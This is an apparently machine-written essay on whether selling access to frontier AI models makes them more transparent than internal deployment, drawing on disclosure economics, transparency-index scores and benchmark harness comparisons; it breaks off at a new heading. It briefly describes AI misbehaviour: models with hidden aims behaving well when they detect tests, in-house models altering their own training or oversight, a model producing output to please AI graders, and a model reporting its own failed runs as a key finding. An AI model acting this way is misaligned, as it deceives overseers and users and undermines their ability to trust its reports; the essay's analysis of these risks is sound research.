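# Does selling access to frontier AI make it more transparent than AI kept for in-house use?

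## The claim and what it compares

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build them and sell access to them. Individuals subscribe to an app such as ChatGPT, while businesses more often use an API, an interface that lets their own software send text to a model on the developer's computers and get text back. In both cases, customers pay for the model's answers but don't receive the model itself, which stays with the developer.

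A company can profit from a frontier AI model by selling access to it, or by keeping it in-house and using it to trade on financial markets, look for new drugs, tune a social network to hold people's attention, or write the code for a better model. Making a model available to people outside the company is external deployment, and using it inside the company is internal deployment. An outsider is anyone without privileged access to the developer, including customers, independent researchers, journalists, rivals, and governments unless a law gives them more access. The claim is that selling access makes frontier AI more transparent because a company that depends on customers has to let outsiders use its models. They can then open an account and question the model themselves, which they can't do if the company sells no access.

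### From revenue to public knowledge

Spelled out, the claim is a chain of four steps:

1. A frontier developer needs revenue.
2. To get it, the developer sells access widely.
3. Many people who do not answer to the developer therefore use the model.
4. What they find out about its abilities and behaviour becomes public knowledge.

The need for revenue is the easiest part to show. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for a planned sale of shares, with the US securities regulator on October 26. From that filing, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion and its money in hand at $131 billion. The difference has to come from customers or from investors who expect the company to find them. Frontier models also cost a great deal to train and lose their value within months, when a newer one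 appears, according to *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). A developer that doesn't sell access to a finished model therefore misses the months when it could earn the most.

But the money may not have to come from selling access. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* considers labs that keep their best models to themselves and use them to build software products, competing with the firms that now pay for access to those models. The article acknowledges that this would probably wreck the labs' API revenue. Customers of the new products would still use the model, but only through the products' features.

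*How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, argues that a model may earn more if only its developer can use it, because an advantage loses value as more people share it and a developer that rents out its model must split the remaining value with the customer. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) also expected that licence income would one day be small compared with what a company could gain by using AI for AI research. These are arguments about incentives, and OpenAI and Anthropic have so far kept selling access. But the arguments show that a company that badly needs money could still decide to keep its best model in-house.

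A company can also sell access only to customers it has approved, which is called gated access. The company still earns revenue, but the model has fewer independent users, and the company has chosen all of them.

Use by many people informs the public only if someone publishes what they find. A customer who catches a model inventing legal citations may simply cancel the subscription, and a rival who measures a model's weaknesses has good reason to keep the results private.

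### What an outsider may want to know

A buyer with an ordinary subscription or API contract gets only black-box access, which is the ability to send inputs and read outputs. White-box access is the ability to inspect the model's internal computations and its weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that training adjusts and that determine how the model answers. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, so the most transparent models by this measure are often free.

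Black-box access answers some questions better than others. It works fairly well for finding out what a model can do, because an outsider can give the model a hard proof or a broken program and see what comes back. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay from METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, illustrates the value of this knowledge with image generators. People are harder to fool with fake photographs if they know that a model can produce convincing ones. However, a buyer's tests can underestimate a model's capabilities. Companies often disable or restrict some capabilities in the version for customers, as Stix and colleagues note, while researchers inside the company may work with a "helpful-only" version that complies with every request.

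How a model behaves is different from what it can do. A model able to deceive its user may never do so, or may do so once in many thousands of conversations. One skilled tester can establish an ability in an afternoon, but a rare habit usually appears only when many people use the model for many different things. Behaviour also depends on the setting. Stix and colleagues raise the possibility that a model used inside the company that developed it has permission to change its own training or the systems that oversee it. Customers cannot recreate that situation, so they cannot see how the model acts in it.

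Outputs reveal much less about how a company built the model, including the data, the training methods and the choices staff made. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, which asks what people learn by working at an AI company, gives the example of character training, the part of training that shapes a model's personality and values. Very little is public about how frontier companies do it, although anyone can pay to talk to the resulting models. The same essay suggests that the details of how companies combine safety training with training for capability may be important for judging the threat from scheming AI, meaning AI that hides its real aims. Even white-box access would reveal only part of this, because a model's weights are produced by training but don't include a record of it.

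Each buyer knows how they use the model, but only the developer can see uses across all buyers. Buyers also can't see what the developer's own staff do with the model. Selling access could therefore reveal a lot about a model's abilities, something about its behaviour, and almost nothing about how it is built or used.

### Signals that only a market produces

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, make the strongest published version of the claim. Their main subject is what AI laws in the United States and Europe leave uncovered, and the contrast between sold and unsold systems is a premise of that analysis. They argue that when a company deploys a system externally, governments and the public learn about it through its arrival on the market, user reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage, and scrutiny by competitors, whether or not the company discloses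 anything. A system used only inside the company "generates no such signals". Outsiders then depend on what the company chooses to disclose, and cannot reliably tell which systems are running, how capable they are, what they are doing, whether staff follow the stated safety rules, or what worrying behaviour has turned up.

In their account, keeping a system in-house has two consequences. First, companies often fix problems that have become public, but they don't face that pressure over a system outsiders can't see. Second, if a company uses its best in-house model to design the next one, outsiders can't examine the choices that determine what the public will get and when.

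Kwon and Casper base their argument for this contrast on how markets work, not on data such as the number of faults that came to light by each route. Their examples fit it reasonably well. For example, their figure for the share of Anthropic's code written by AI, about 90 percent, comes from a remark by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, which is the sort of voluntary disclosure they describe.

But "no such signals" goes too far, because a signal about unsold models has reached the public through a reporter. On November 24, 2026, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at both companies doubted whether some models could ever be released safely. More than two dozen sources told Mills that AI's power was outrunning human control of it. This signal is much weaker than what the public can learn from a model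 on sale, because readers learned that insiders were worried but could not question the models themselves. A sceptic can repeat someone else's test of a model on sale the same day, while knowledge of an unsold one depends on an insider deciding to talk and on others believing that person.

### Does a model on sale count as internally deployed?

Concern about AI used only inside the companies that develop it is fairly recent. In January 2025, METR complained that companies exposed the public to risks without its knowledge or consent by developing models in secret and announcing them only on release. That April, Stix and colleagues, most of them at Apollo Research, brought internal deployment into the governance debate with a long report on its risks and how companies might control it. They defined internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization".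 Kwon and Casper adopted almost the same wording.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines an internally deployed model as one that does privileged tasks inside a lab, meaning tasks that materially shape the developer's research, development or infrastructure. These include writing training data, evaluating models, doing safety research and maintaining the company's core systems. The model does not have to be used exclusively in-house, so one that customers can also use still counts. The paper calls models that only the developer can use "unreleased models" and treats their risks as related to those of internally deployed models but distinct.

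The exclusive definition makes selling a system look more revealing than it is, as OpenAI's coding agent Codex shows. OpenAI has stated, in a passage quoted by Charnock and colleagues, that its research team used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Under the exclusive definition this is not internal deployment, because OpenAI also sells Codex to customers, so Codex counts as a system open to market scrutiny. Yet customers can find out only how well Codex debugs their own code. They cannot find out what Codex had permission to touch during OpenAI's training run, what it changed there, or whether a person checked the changes. Outsiders know about this use only because OpenAI mentioned it.

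Defenders of the definition could reply that Stix and colleagues and Kwon and Casper speak of AI systems, and a system includes the prompts, tools and permissions around a model. Codex with access to OpenAI's training cluster could then count as a different system from the Codex on sale, and as an exclusively internal one. But the definition would then depend on where one system stops and the next begins. Kwon and Casper stress how hard that boundary is to draw inside a company, where systems call on one another and change from week to week. Their first example of internal deployment is Claude Code, which Anthropic also sells.

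The wider definition is more useful for a question about selling because it separates where a model is used from who can get access to it. An internally deployed model may also be on sale, or it may be unreleased, and what outsiders can see of it differs between the two cases.

### More transparent than what?

"More transparent" needs something to be compared with, and there are two candidates.

One comparison is with the same company's unreleased models. Every seller has some, if only for a while. Stix and colleagues report that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before the public got it, and an Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. As of late 2026, people openly disagree about this release lag, the time between a model's first wide use inside a company and its availability to the public.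 Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, calls it "bad for transparency" and would allow labs to use only publicly released models for their own research and development. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, wants a rule that no model may help build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days, partly to alert the public and governments. Brinton and Patel both assume that release informs people, which is the second half of the chain.

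Patel also expects the first half to weaken. Releasing a model takes work on safeguards, legal questions and product design that doesn't speed up a lab's own research, and reaching superintelligence first may be worth far more than customers would pay for today's models. *Model access for third parties* expects outsiders' loss of access to be more severe if the best models are not released at all, or are released only to partners such as the military, than if their release is delayed.

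An advantage of this comparison is that both models come from the same company, with the same managers, legal position and reporters following it. A difference in what outsiders know about the models is therefore probably due to the release. However, the release can also reveal something about the unreleased model. Charnock and colleagues observe that if the two belong to the same family, outsiders can infer something about the safety training the unreleased model has probably had.

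The other candidate is a firm that sells no access and uses its AI only for its own profit. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that says it has "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence, may come close. Stix and colleagues infer that it will very likely keep everything it builds before then in-house. It has yet to show that it can make a profit that way. A seller could be far more open than such a firm about the models it sells access to, but no more open about its other models.

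It is harder here to attribute the difference in transparency to selling access, because the firms differ in so many other ways. Anthropic's finances are on record because it wants to sell shares, and a trading firm that went public would also have to file a prospectus, even if it had never sold access to a model. Firms also sometimes disclose AI that they keep in-house. Meta used TestGen-LLM, a tool that writes software tests, only on its own platforms, and outsiders know about it from an academic paper. Since only private AI that has been disclosed can be included in the comparison, private AI will look more open than it really is.

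## Why a seller has to show what a model can do

A buyer who has never used a model doesn't know what its answers are worth. The seller, having trained and tested the model, knows much more and wants a good price. Decades of economic research on this kind of gap in knowledge explain why a seller of information has to let buyers try it, and why a seller might also volunteer facts that no trial would reveal.

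### Arrow's paradox and the metered model

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, observed that a buyer can't tell what a piece of information is worth until he has it, "but then he has in effect acquired it without cost". Suppose a chemist has found a cheaper way to make a drug and offers the method to a manufacturer for $1 million. The manufacturer wants to see the method before paying, but after seeing it has no reason to pay. If the chemist refuses to explain the method, the manufacturer has to guess its value. Arrow suggested that such a buyer might go by what similar information had been worth in the past, in which case an unusually good method would sell for an ordinary price.

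A buyer who does pay poses another problem, because he can copy the information at little cost and pass it on. Arrow argued that without special legal protection, the owner's "only effective monopoly" is to use the information himself. He added that the owner may be worse at exploiting it than others. A developer deciding whether to sell its model or keep it in-house faces much the same trade-off.

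A model's weights are information in Arrow's sense, since they are a file that a buyer could copy. A developer that handed over the file for inspection would have given away the product. An API avoids this by selling only the model's answers, usually priced by the amount of text that goes in and out. Arrow had recognized that the paradox disappears if the seller can keep property rights in the use of the information, and metered access achieves this largely by technical means. A software firm can spend $20 to have a model repair some of the firm's broken programs, then decide whether to spend $20,000 a month. The firm learns what the model can do for it but still can't run the model without paying. The protection is incomplete because customers keep the answers, and enough answers can help train a rival model.

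Trials also inform people who don't plan to buy. Under broad access, a developer can't easily tell a researcher looking for flaws from a firm considering a subscription, so both can run the same tests. A developer with gated access also has to convince buyers, but can do so in private. A trading firm that uses its own model has no buyers, so Arrow's paradox gives it no reason to demonstrate what the model can do.

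### Why silence should look bad

A buyer who tries a model learns only about what they think to test. Two papers from 1981 give a reason to expect sellers to disclose the rest without being asked.

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller of boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller may not lie but may say as little as he likes. If he says that a box holds at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because if it held seven he would have said so and got a better price. If he says nothing, they should assume that the box is empty. So the seller does best to state the true number. This result holds even for a monopolist who will never deal with the same buyers again, and who therefore has the strongest temptation to mislead them.

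Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one but can't falsify any. The buyer assumes anything the salesman withholds is bad, so the salesman withholds nothing.

Suppose sellers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay one dollar for each point of quality they expect. At first, buyers assume that a seller who discloses nothing is average, and they pay $50. Sellers above 50 can get a higher price by disclosing their quality, so they do. The sellers who still disclose nothing now average 25, so buyers lower their offer to $25, and the sellers between 25 and 50 disclose too.

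| Round | Price for a silent seller | Sellers who now disclose | Average quality of those still silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | above 50 | 25 |
| 2 | $25 | 25 to 50 | 12.5 |
| 3 | $12.50 | 12.5 to 25 | 6.25 |
| 4 | $6.25 | 6.25 to 12.5 | about 3.1 |

After *n* rounds, only sellers with quality below 100/2ⁿ are still silent. After ten rounds, the threshold is about 0.1, and in the limit only a seller with zero quality has nothing to gain by speaking. Economists call this unravelling. The original papers have no rounds, because buyers work through the whole chain of reasoning at once.

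Grossman asked what a law requiring disclosure would add to a law against lying. If unravelling worked fully, such a law would add very little, because selling a model would be enough to make its developer reveal everything it knew about the model's quality. But unravelling works fully only if disclosure costs the seller little and buyers can check the seller's claims, care about the quality in question, and notice when a seller is silent about it.

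### How well AI models meet the conditions

Claims about ability are fairly easy to check. If a developer announces that its model solves 80 percent of a public set of programming problems, customers and independent testers can test it on the same problems. But only someone with access to the training data can confirm a claim that it contained no pirated books. Some claims are too vague for anyone to check, such as Grossman's example of a doctor who calls himself the best ulcer doctor in the world. A developer's claim that its model is the safest on the market is similarly hard to check.

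Even a small disclosure cost stops the unravelling early. On the scale above, if disclosure costs $10, a seller of quality 20 would net $10 by disclosing. Buyers would pay the same for a silent seller if only those from 0 to 20 stayed silent, because that is the group's average quality. Sellers below 20 therefore stay silent. If disclosure costs $50, nobody discloses.

Many facts about AI would take almost no effort to publish, but publishing them could help rivals. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) points out that companies know their training compute, the amount of calculation that went into building a model, and could release the figure right away. Google withheld it from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a survey of what AI companies make public. In a reply reproduced in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025),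 Google argued that specific numbers could give competitors an idea of its methods.

Buyers care a great deal about whether a model writes working code. But much of what the public wants to know about a model concerns people other than the buyer, such as whether it would help someone plan an attack or how much water its training used. If buyers would pay the same price whatever the answer, the developer with the best record gains nothing by publishing it, and the unravelling never starts.

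Buyers also have to notice when a seller discloses nothing. Suppose half of them never notice and keep expecting a quality of 50 from silent sellers, and the price is the average of what the two groups would pay. Then every seller with a quality below about 33 does better by staying silent.

Milgrom's model is stricter still, because it assumes the buyer can check a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". He mentioned but didn't explore the case where a buyer can't tell how much the seller knows, which is common in AI. When a developer publishes no test of whether its model deceives users, a customer can't tell whether the developer never ran the test or ran it and disliked the result. If half the sellers on the 0-to-100 scale had never measured their own quality, and buyers couldn't tell which half, sellers who knew they were below about 41 could stay silent and be mistaken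 for those who hadn't measured.

Buyers also have limited attention. Milgrom showed that if a buyer can take in only a few facts, the seller may present the most favourable ones. A launch announcement that lists a dozen benchmark scores, chosen from hundreds of available tests, would fit this pattern.

### Qualities that use does not reveal

Phillip Nelson distinguished two kinds of quality in 1970. Buyers can judge search qualities, such as the style of a dress, before they pay. They can judge experience qualities, such as the taste of tinned tuna, only by using the product. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which buyers can't judge even after use, or can judge only at great expense. For example, a patient who recovers from an operation may never know whether it was necessary.

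A model's price and speed are search qualities. Coding skill is an experience quality, although a trial costs so little that the difference hardly matters. But training data, hidden aims and rare dangerous behaviour are mostly credence qualities. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, a customer who has 1,000 conversations with it has about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. A hidden aim may be even harder to spot, since the model could behave well whenever it detects signs of a test.

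Grossman thought a warranty could help where a seller can't prove quality directly. A lawyer may be unable to prove his skill, but he can offer a client a fee of $1,000 if he loses the case and $10,000 if he wins. The client then has less need to judge the lawyer's skill, and has reason to doubt a lawyer who refuses such terms. This works because both sides can see who won. An AI developer could refund customers for code that fails. But a model's hidden aim may produce no visible failure for years, and the damage from dangerous behaviour could exceed any refund or fall on people who bought nothing. Grossman's main result also assumes the buyer can't affect the chance of failure, whereas a model's behaviour depends partly on the instructions and tools the customer gives it.

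The market gives developers good reason to show what their models can do, but little reason to reveal where their data came from or how their models might go wrong.

### What companies publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is one way to test that prediction. Researchers from Stanford and other universities have published three editions, the latest in December 2025. The index scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about its flagship model, with one point for each question on which the company has published enough information. Of the questions, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data, computing power and labour, 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and 36 cover its use and the company's policies after release.

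For the 2025 edition, seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public sources. Two researchers scored each answer independently, and the companies could contest the results. The 13 companies averaged 40.69 points. IBM came first with 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Of the best-known frontier developers, Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35.

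Companies publish more about ability than about danger. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies had released the results of capability tests, but only four had tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Companies scored lowest on the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, earning 15 percent of the available points. They earned 26 percent on computing power. This is broadly what one would expect if companies disclose what helps sell the product.

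Yet companies rarely publish what an outsider would need to check the test results. Only two released the code and prompts for their capability tests. None reported how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, even though a model that has already seen the questions may score well from memory. Capabilities as a whole therefore earned only 40 percent of the available points. Buyers may put up with this because they can try the model on their own work.

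Companies scored much higher on some subjects that have little to do with the disclosure argument. They earned 69 percent on both release practices and acceptable-use rules, and all 13 published terms of use and a log of changes to the model. Customers need such documents to use the product, and Wan and colleagues note that terms of use also help the company defend itself in court. Selling a model creates paperwork that an in-house model wouldn't need, but most of it is about the customer's use of the product. Companies mostly keep what they learn from their customers private. They earned just 25 percent on usage data, and none gave detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model.

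If buyers took missing information as a bad sign, IBM's disclosures should have put pressure on its competitors to disclose more. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing what went into its model. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI earned no more than three each, and Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Anthropic states in its report that the information is proprietary on 27 questions, and Amazon acknowledges 33 gaps in its own. The companies have kept selling, so either few buyers read these reports or the missing facts don't change what they will pay.

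Some disclosure has gone into reverse. In 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data and OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power. In 2025 neither did. The average score also fell, but it is a poor guide to the trend:

| Edition | Companies | Average score | How the researchers got the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | Searched public sources |
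| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Companies wrote reports |
| 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | Seven companies wrote reports; researchers compiled six |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the change in method. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 questions as the first edition, but companies could now add information they had never published, and each did so on an average of 16.6 questions. For 2025 the researchers made several questions stricter and kept only nine of the 100 unchanged. The mix of companies changed too. Seven of the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 lost points, which is better evidence of a real decline, while IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, gained. But the questions changed for these nine companies as well, so the individual facts that companies stopped publishing are stronger evidence than the total scores.

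### Do companies that sell to businesses disclose more?

A business that builds a model into its own product takes on some of the model's risks, so it has more reason than a casual user to ask about data and safeguards. It also often has staff who can understand the answers. Wan and colleagues offer this as an explanation for one of their clearest results. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68 points. The seven that offer both a consumer app and an API, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, averaged about 30. Meta and Midjourney, which mainly serve consumers, averaged about 22.

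Some of the gap could come from how the researchers collected the information. Reports that companies wrote themselves scored about twice as high as those the researchers compiled, and all four business sellers wrote their own. But Google, OpenAI and Meta also wrote their own and averaged only about 36, so the collection method can't explain the whole gap.

The three top scorers don't build the most expensive models, which is a bigger problem for the claim about frontier AI. IBM said one of its Granite models cost $10 million in total, and Writer said its own cost $7 million to $8 million. Companies that spend much less on a model may have less to lose by explaining how they built it. Amazon, the largest of the four sellers to businesses, scored 39, below both Anthropic and Google. One company that declined to take part told the researchers that this kind of transparency was not appropriate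 for companies focused on business customers. Business buyers may well get more information, but the index is only weak evidence that selling to them makes frontier developers more open to the public.

The disclosure argument explains why a seller would inform its buyers. An apple seller does this with a label on the box that anyone can read, but a large business buying AI can ask for a private briefing under a confidential contract. Partnership on AI is a non-profit that works with AI companies and civil-society groups. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* warns that model providers increasingly share information privately, and describes progress on public disclosure as uneven.

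### What an index of published documents cannot show

A company earns a point by making the required information public. The scorers can't inspect the company's training data or computers to check whether the information is true. Under the 2025 rules, a company can also earn some points by stating that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it.

A count of points also gives little idea of how useful a disclosure is. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue that companies should first ask who needs the information and what decision it will inform. They cite a September 2026 report in which Anthropic described misuse of its models that it had disrupted, including a surveillance system in Mali that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards. Governments and security teams can act on details like these. In the index, reporting on misuse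 is worth one point, the same as naming the company that supplied the computers.

People who use a model can also learn much that documents leave out. OpenAI, Google and xAI earned no points on the index in 2025 for basic information about their models, such as size and design, yet anyone with an account could test how well those models wrote code. The index therefore understates how much outsiders can learn about a model on sale, especially about its abilities.

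The index also cannot show whether selling AI makes a company more transparent than keeping it in-house. Wan and colleagues excluded any developer that had not released a model in 2025 and scored the rest on their flagship models, so the index compares only companies that release models and has no score for a firm that keeps all of its AI in-house.

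## What can be learned by buying access

Anyone with an account can test a model on questions its developer never addressed in a document. To turn the answers into public knowledge, a tester has to choose tasks, set the conditions under which the model attempts them, run them, grade the results and publish. Some of these choices can change a score by more than the gap between two rival models.

Sellers publish scores too, but they pick which ones. OpenAI released its model GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 with graphs of nine benchmarks, one of them OpenAI's own. In most, Astra roughly matches Anthropic's best models at a much lower price. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, remarked that companies always select such graphs to some extent to produce this kind of picture.

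OpenAI's launch text, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also advertises better coding. In an outside test, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked Astra first overall on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design and law, but called it bad at software engineering. Lee had found a similar weakness in the previous version, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led the research group Epoch AI's overall capabilities index with 166, but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering by 164 to 167. A model can improve at coding and still be worse than a rival, and the launch text mentions only the improvement.

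### Tasks the model has not seen

A model can score well on a public benchmark from memory, so testers hold some tasks back. ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, runs the ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests, meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation reports top scores only on its semi-private and private tasks. The semi-private set exists because testing a model behind an API means sending the tasks to its developer. ARC Prize keeps the fully private set for programs it can run offline.

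Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with tasks and data made by experts, has compared the two kinds of test. GDPval is a public benchmark of professional work that OpenAI created. Mercor lists each model's score on it next to the score on Mercor's own extended version:

| Model | Original GDPval | Mercor's extension | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
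| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Harder tasks would lower every score, so the drop alone doesn't prove that anyone trained on the public questions. The change in ranking is more suspicious, since Fable 5 scored lowest of the five on the original and highest on the extension. The other four may have been adapted more closely to the public tasks, or the new tasks may just suit Fable 5. Mercor has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the alternative to public tests.

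### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, the latest test in the series, consists of small two-dimensional games without instructions. The model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with human testers. A program called a harness connects the model to the game and determines, among other things, what the model can remember between moves.

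In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. OpenAI investigated the low score and published its findings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see a list of past moves and some short notes, but it had to work out the game again on every move. OpenAI turned on two API settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

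ARC Prize answered, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that official scores use one standard setup, without provider-specific settings, so that comparisons are fair. But when GPT-6 Astra came out in September, the foundation tested it in both the standard setup and one adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores from 17.5 to 62.7 percent in the standard setup, depending on how much reasoning effort the tester selected. In the adapted setup, the model scored at least 96.7 percent, even with reasoning effort set to none, and at best 99.9 percent. Much of the apparent difference in intelligence therefore comes from memory.

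OpenAI's launch text, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the score as 99.9 percent. ARC Prize published that figure on the same day as Astra's score in the standard harness, 62.7 percent, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported on the gap. Comparing the 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent means comparing two setups as well as two models. When both models use the standard harness, the score rises from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still an enormous increase.

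The choice of setup can even reverse a ranking. The results table that ARC Prize keeps on its website doesn't label the setup, while Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives scores for the standard harness:

| Model | ARC Prize's results table | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | 49.8% |

OpenAI leads by about two points in one column and trails Anthropic by about eleven in the other. Customers who use ChatGPT, or who switch on the recommended settings, get results closer to those of the adapted version. A firm whose own software discards the model's reasoning between steps should expect results closer to those of the standard version. Buyers know that the score depends on the setup because an outsider ran the same model both ways, and they could not have learned this from the launch figure for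 GPT-6 Astra.

### What it costs to find out

For GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize tested six levels of effort in each harness. The listed costs of the 12 runs total about $358,000, far more than most academic budgets allow. A tester who has results on launch day must also have had the model before it went on sale, which requires the seller's cooperation. An independent researcher with an ordinary account can start only after release and play only the 25 public games. Selling access lets anyone test a model in principle, but a few well-funded organisations produce most of the scores that people quote.

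Smaller tests cost less to run but give noisier results. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* has more than 600 unpublished tasks in six areas of business. Each task gives the model a simulated company and a request. The grading program checks only the company's records afterwards, not what the model wrote about its work. In human resources, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 43.33 percent and Gemini 4 Argon scores 39.17 percent. If each area has about 100 tasks, the lead is about four tasks. The standard error of the difference, the typical size of a gap due to chance, would be about seven points if the two results were independent, so the lead could easily be luck.

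Grading a report or a design is harder than checking a database. Many benchmarks use another AI model as the grader, but Mowshowitz thinks Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. Human graders avoid that weakness but cost much more. In the Remote Labor Index, a test built on paid freelance projects, human evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 met that standard on 15.8 percent of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 on 6.3 percent. The best agent managed 2.5 percent when the test came out, though the newer models also had better supporting software.

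### Equal on an index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch AI has tested models on 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). People at Epoch check each result against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet, and the score is the share of requirements met. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each averaged 65 percent in October 2026.

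The next versions' scores diverged. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two roughly tie on Epoch's capabilities index, so a buyer who relied on the index would expect little difference between them.

One of the October failures suggests why benchmarks can miss such a gap. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models. A benchmark with a clear question and a checkable answer gives a model few chances to make this kind of mistake. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement.

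The study is small, and its tasks suit one research group. Hong's finding that no model met the employee standard also depends partly on how Epoch picks the tasks. In October, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, so tasks that models can do tend to be dropped. That doesn't explain the 17-point gap, since both models faced the same tasks, but with so few tasks, some unlucky attempts could account for part of it.

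The index has its own uncertainties. Lee gives Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while Mantell and Stewart give it 166. Epoch estimates all models' scores together from many benchmarks, so new results can change a model's score even if the model hasn't changed. In eight recent reviews of other people's benchmarks, Epoch marked one as verified and three as flawed, and found that the other four had published too little information to judge.

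### How often a model guesses

A test score usually counts correct answers and treats a wrong answer the same as an admission of ignorance. The testing firm Artificial Analysis separates the two in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in which a model may decline to answer. What the firm calls the hallucination rate is, roughly,

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + refusals to answer).

Suppose two models face 1,000 questions. The first gets 600 right, gets 236 wrong and declines 164, so it gives a wrong answer to 59 percent (236/400) of the questions it doesn't get right. The second gets 500 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 480, for a rate of 4 percent (20/500). The first model gets 100 more questions right, but it gives almost 12 times as many false answers.

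Models on sale differ by about this much. Artificial Analysis measured 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, from November 2026. Its other tests that autumn gave 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. None of the nine benchmarks in OpenAI's launch graphs reports this rate separately, though someone who uses a model to look up drug doses may care more about it than about any of the nine.

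A short factual test can provoke guessing thousands of times, but broader claims about behaviour are more contentious. GDPx, the benchmark that Kan and colleagues ran, includes a group of tasks on alignment, meaning how well a model keeps to what people want from it. Astra scored 37.6 percent on this group, against 9.3 percent for the next best model, largely because in healthcare and insurance tasks it asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. Mowshowitz quotes this result but still considers Astra "pretty misaligned" because it tends to go beyond what the user asked for. The two judgements cover different behaviour, and an alignment score reflects only the situations in the benchmark's tasks.

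### Has the model behind the API changed?

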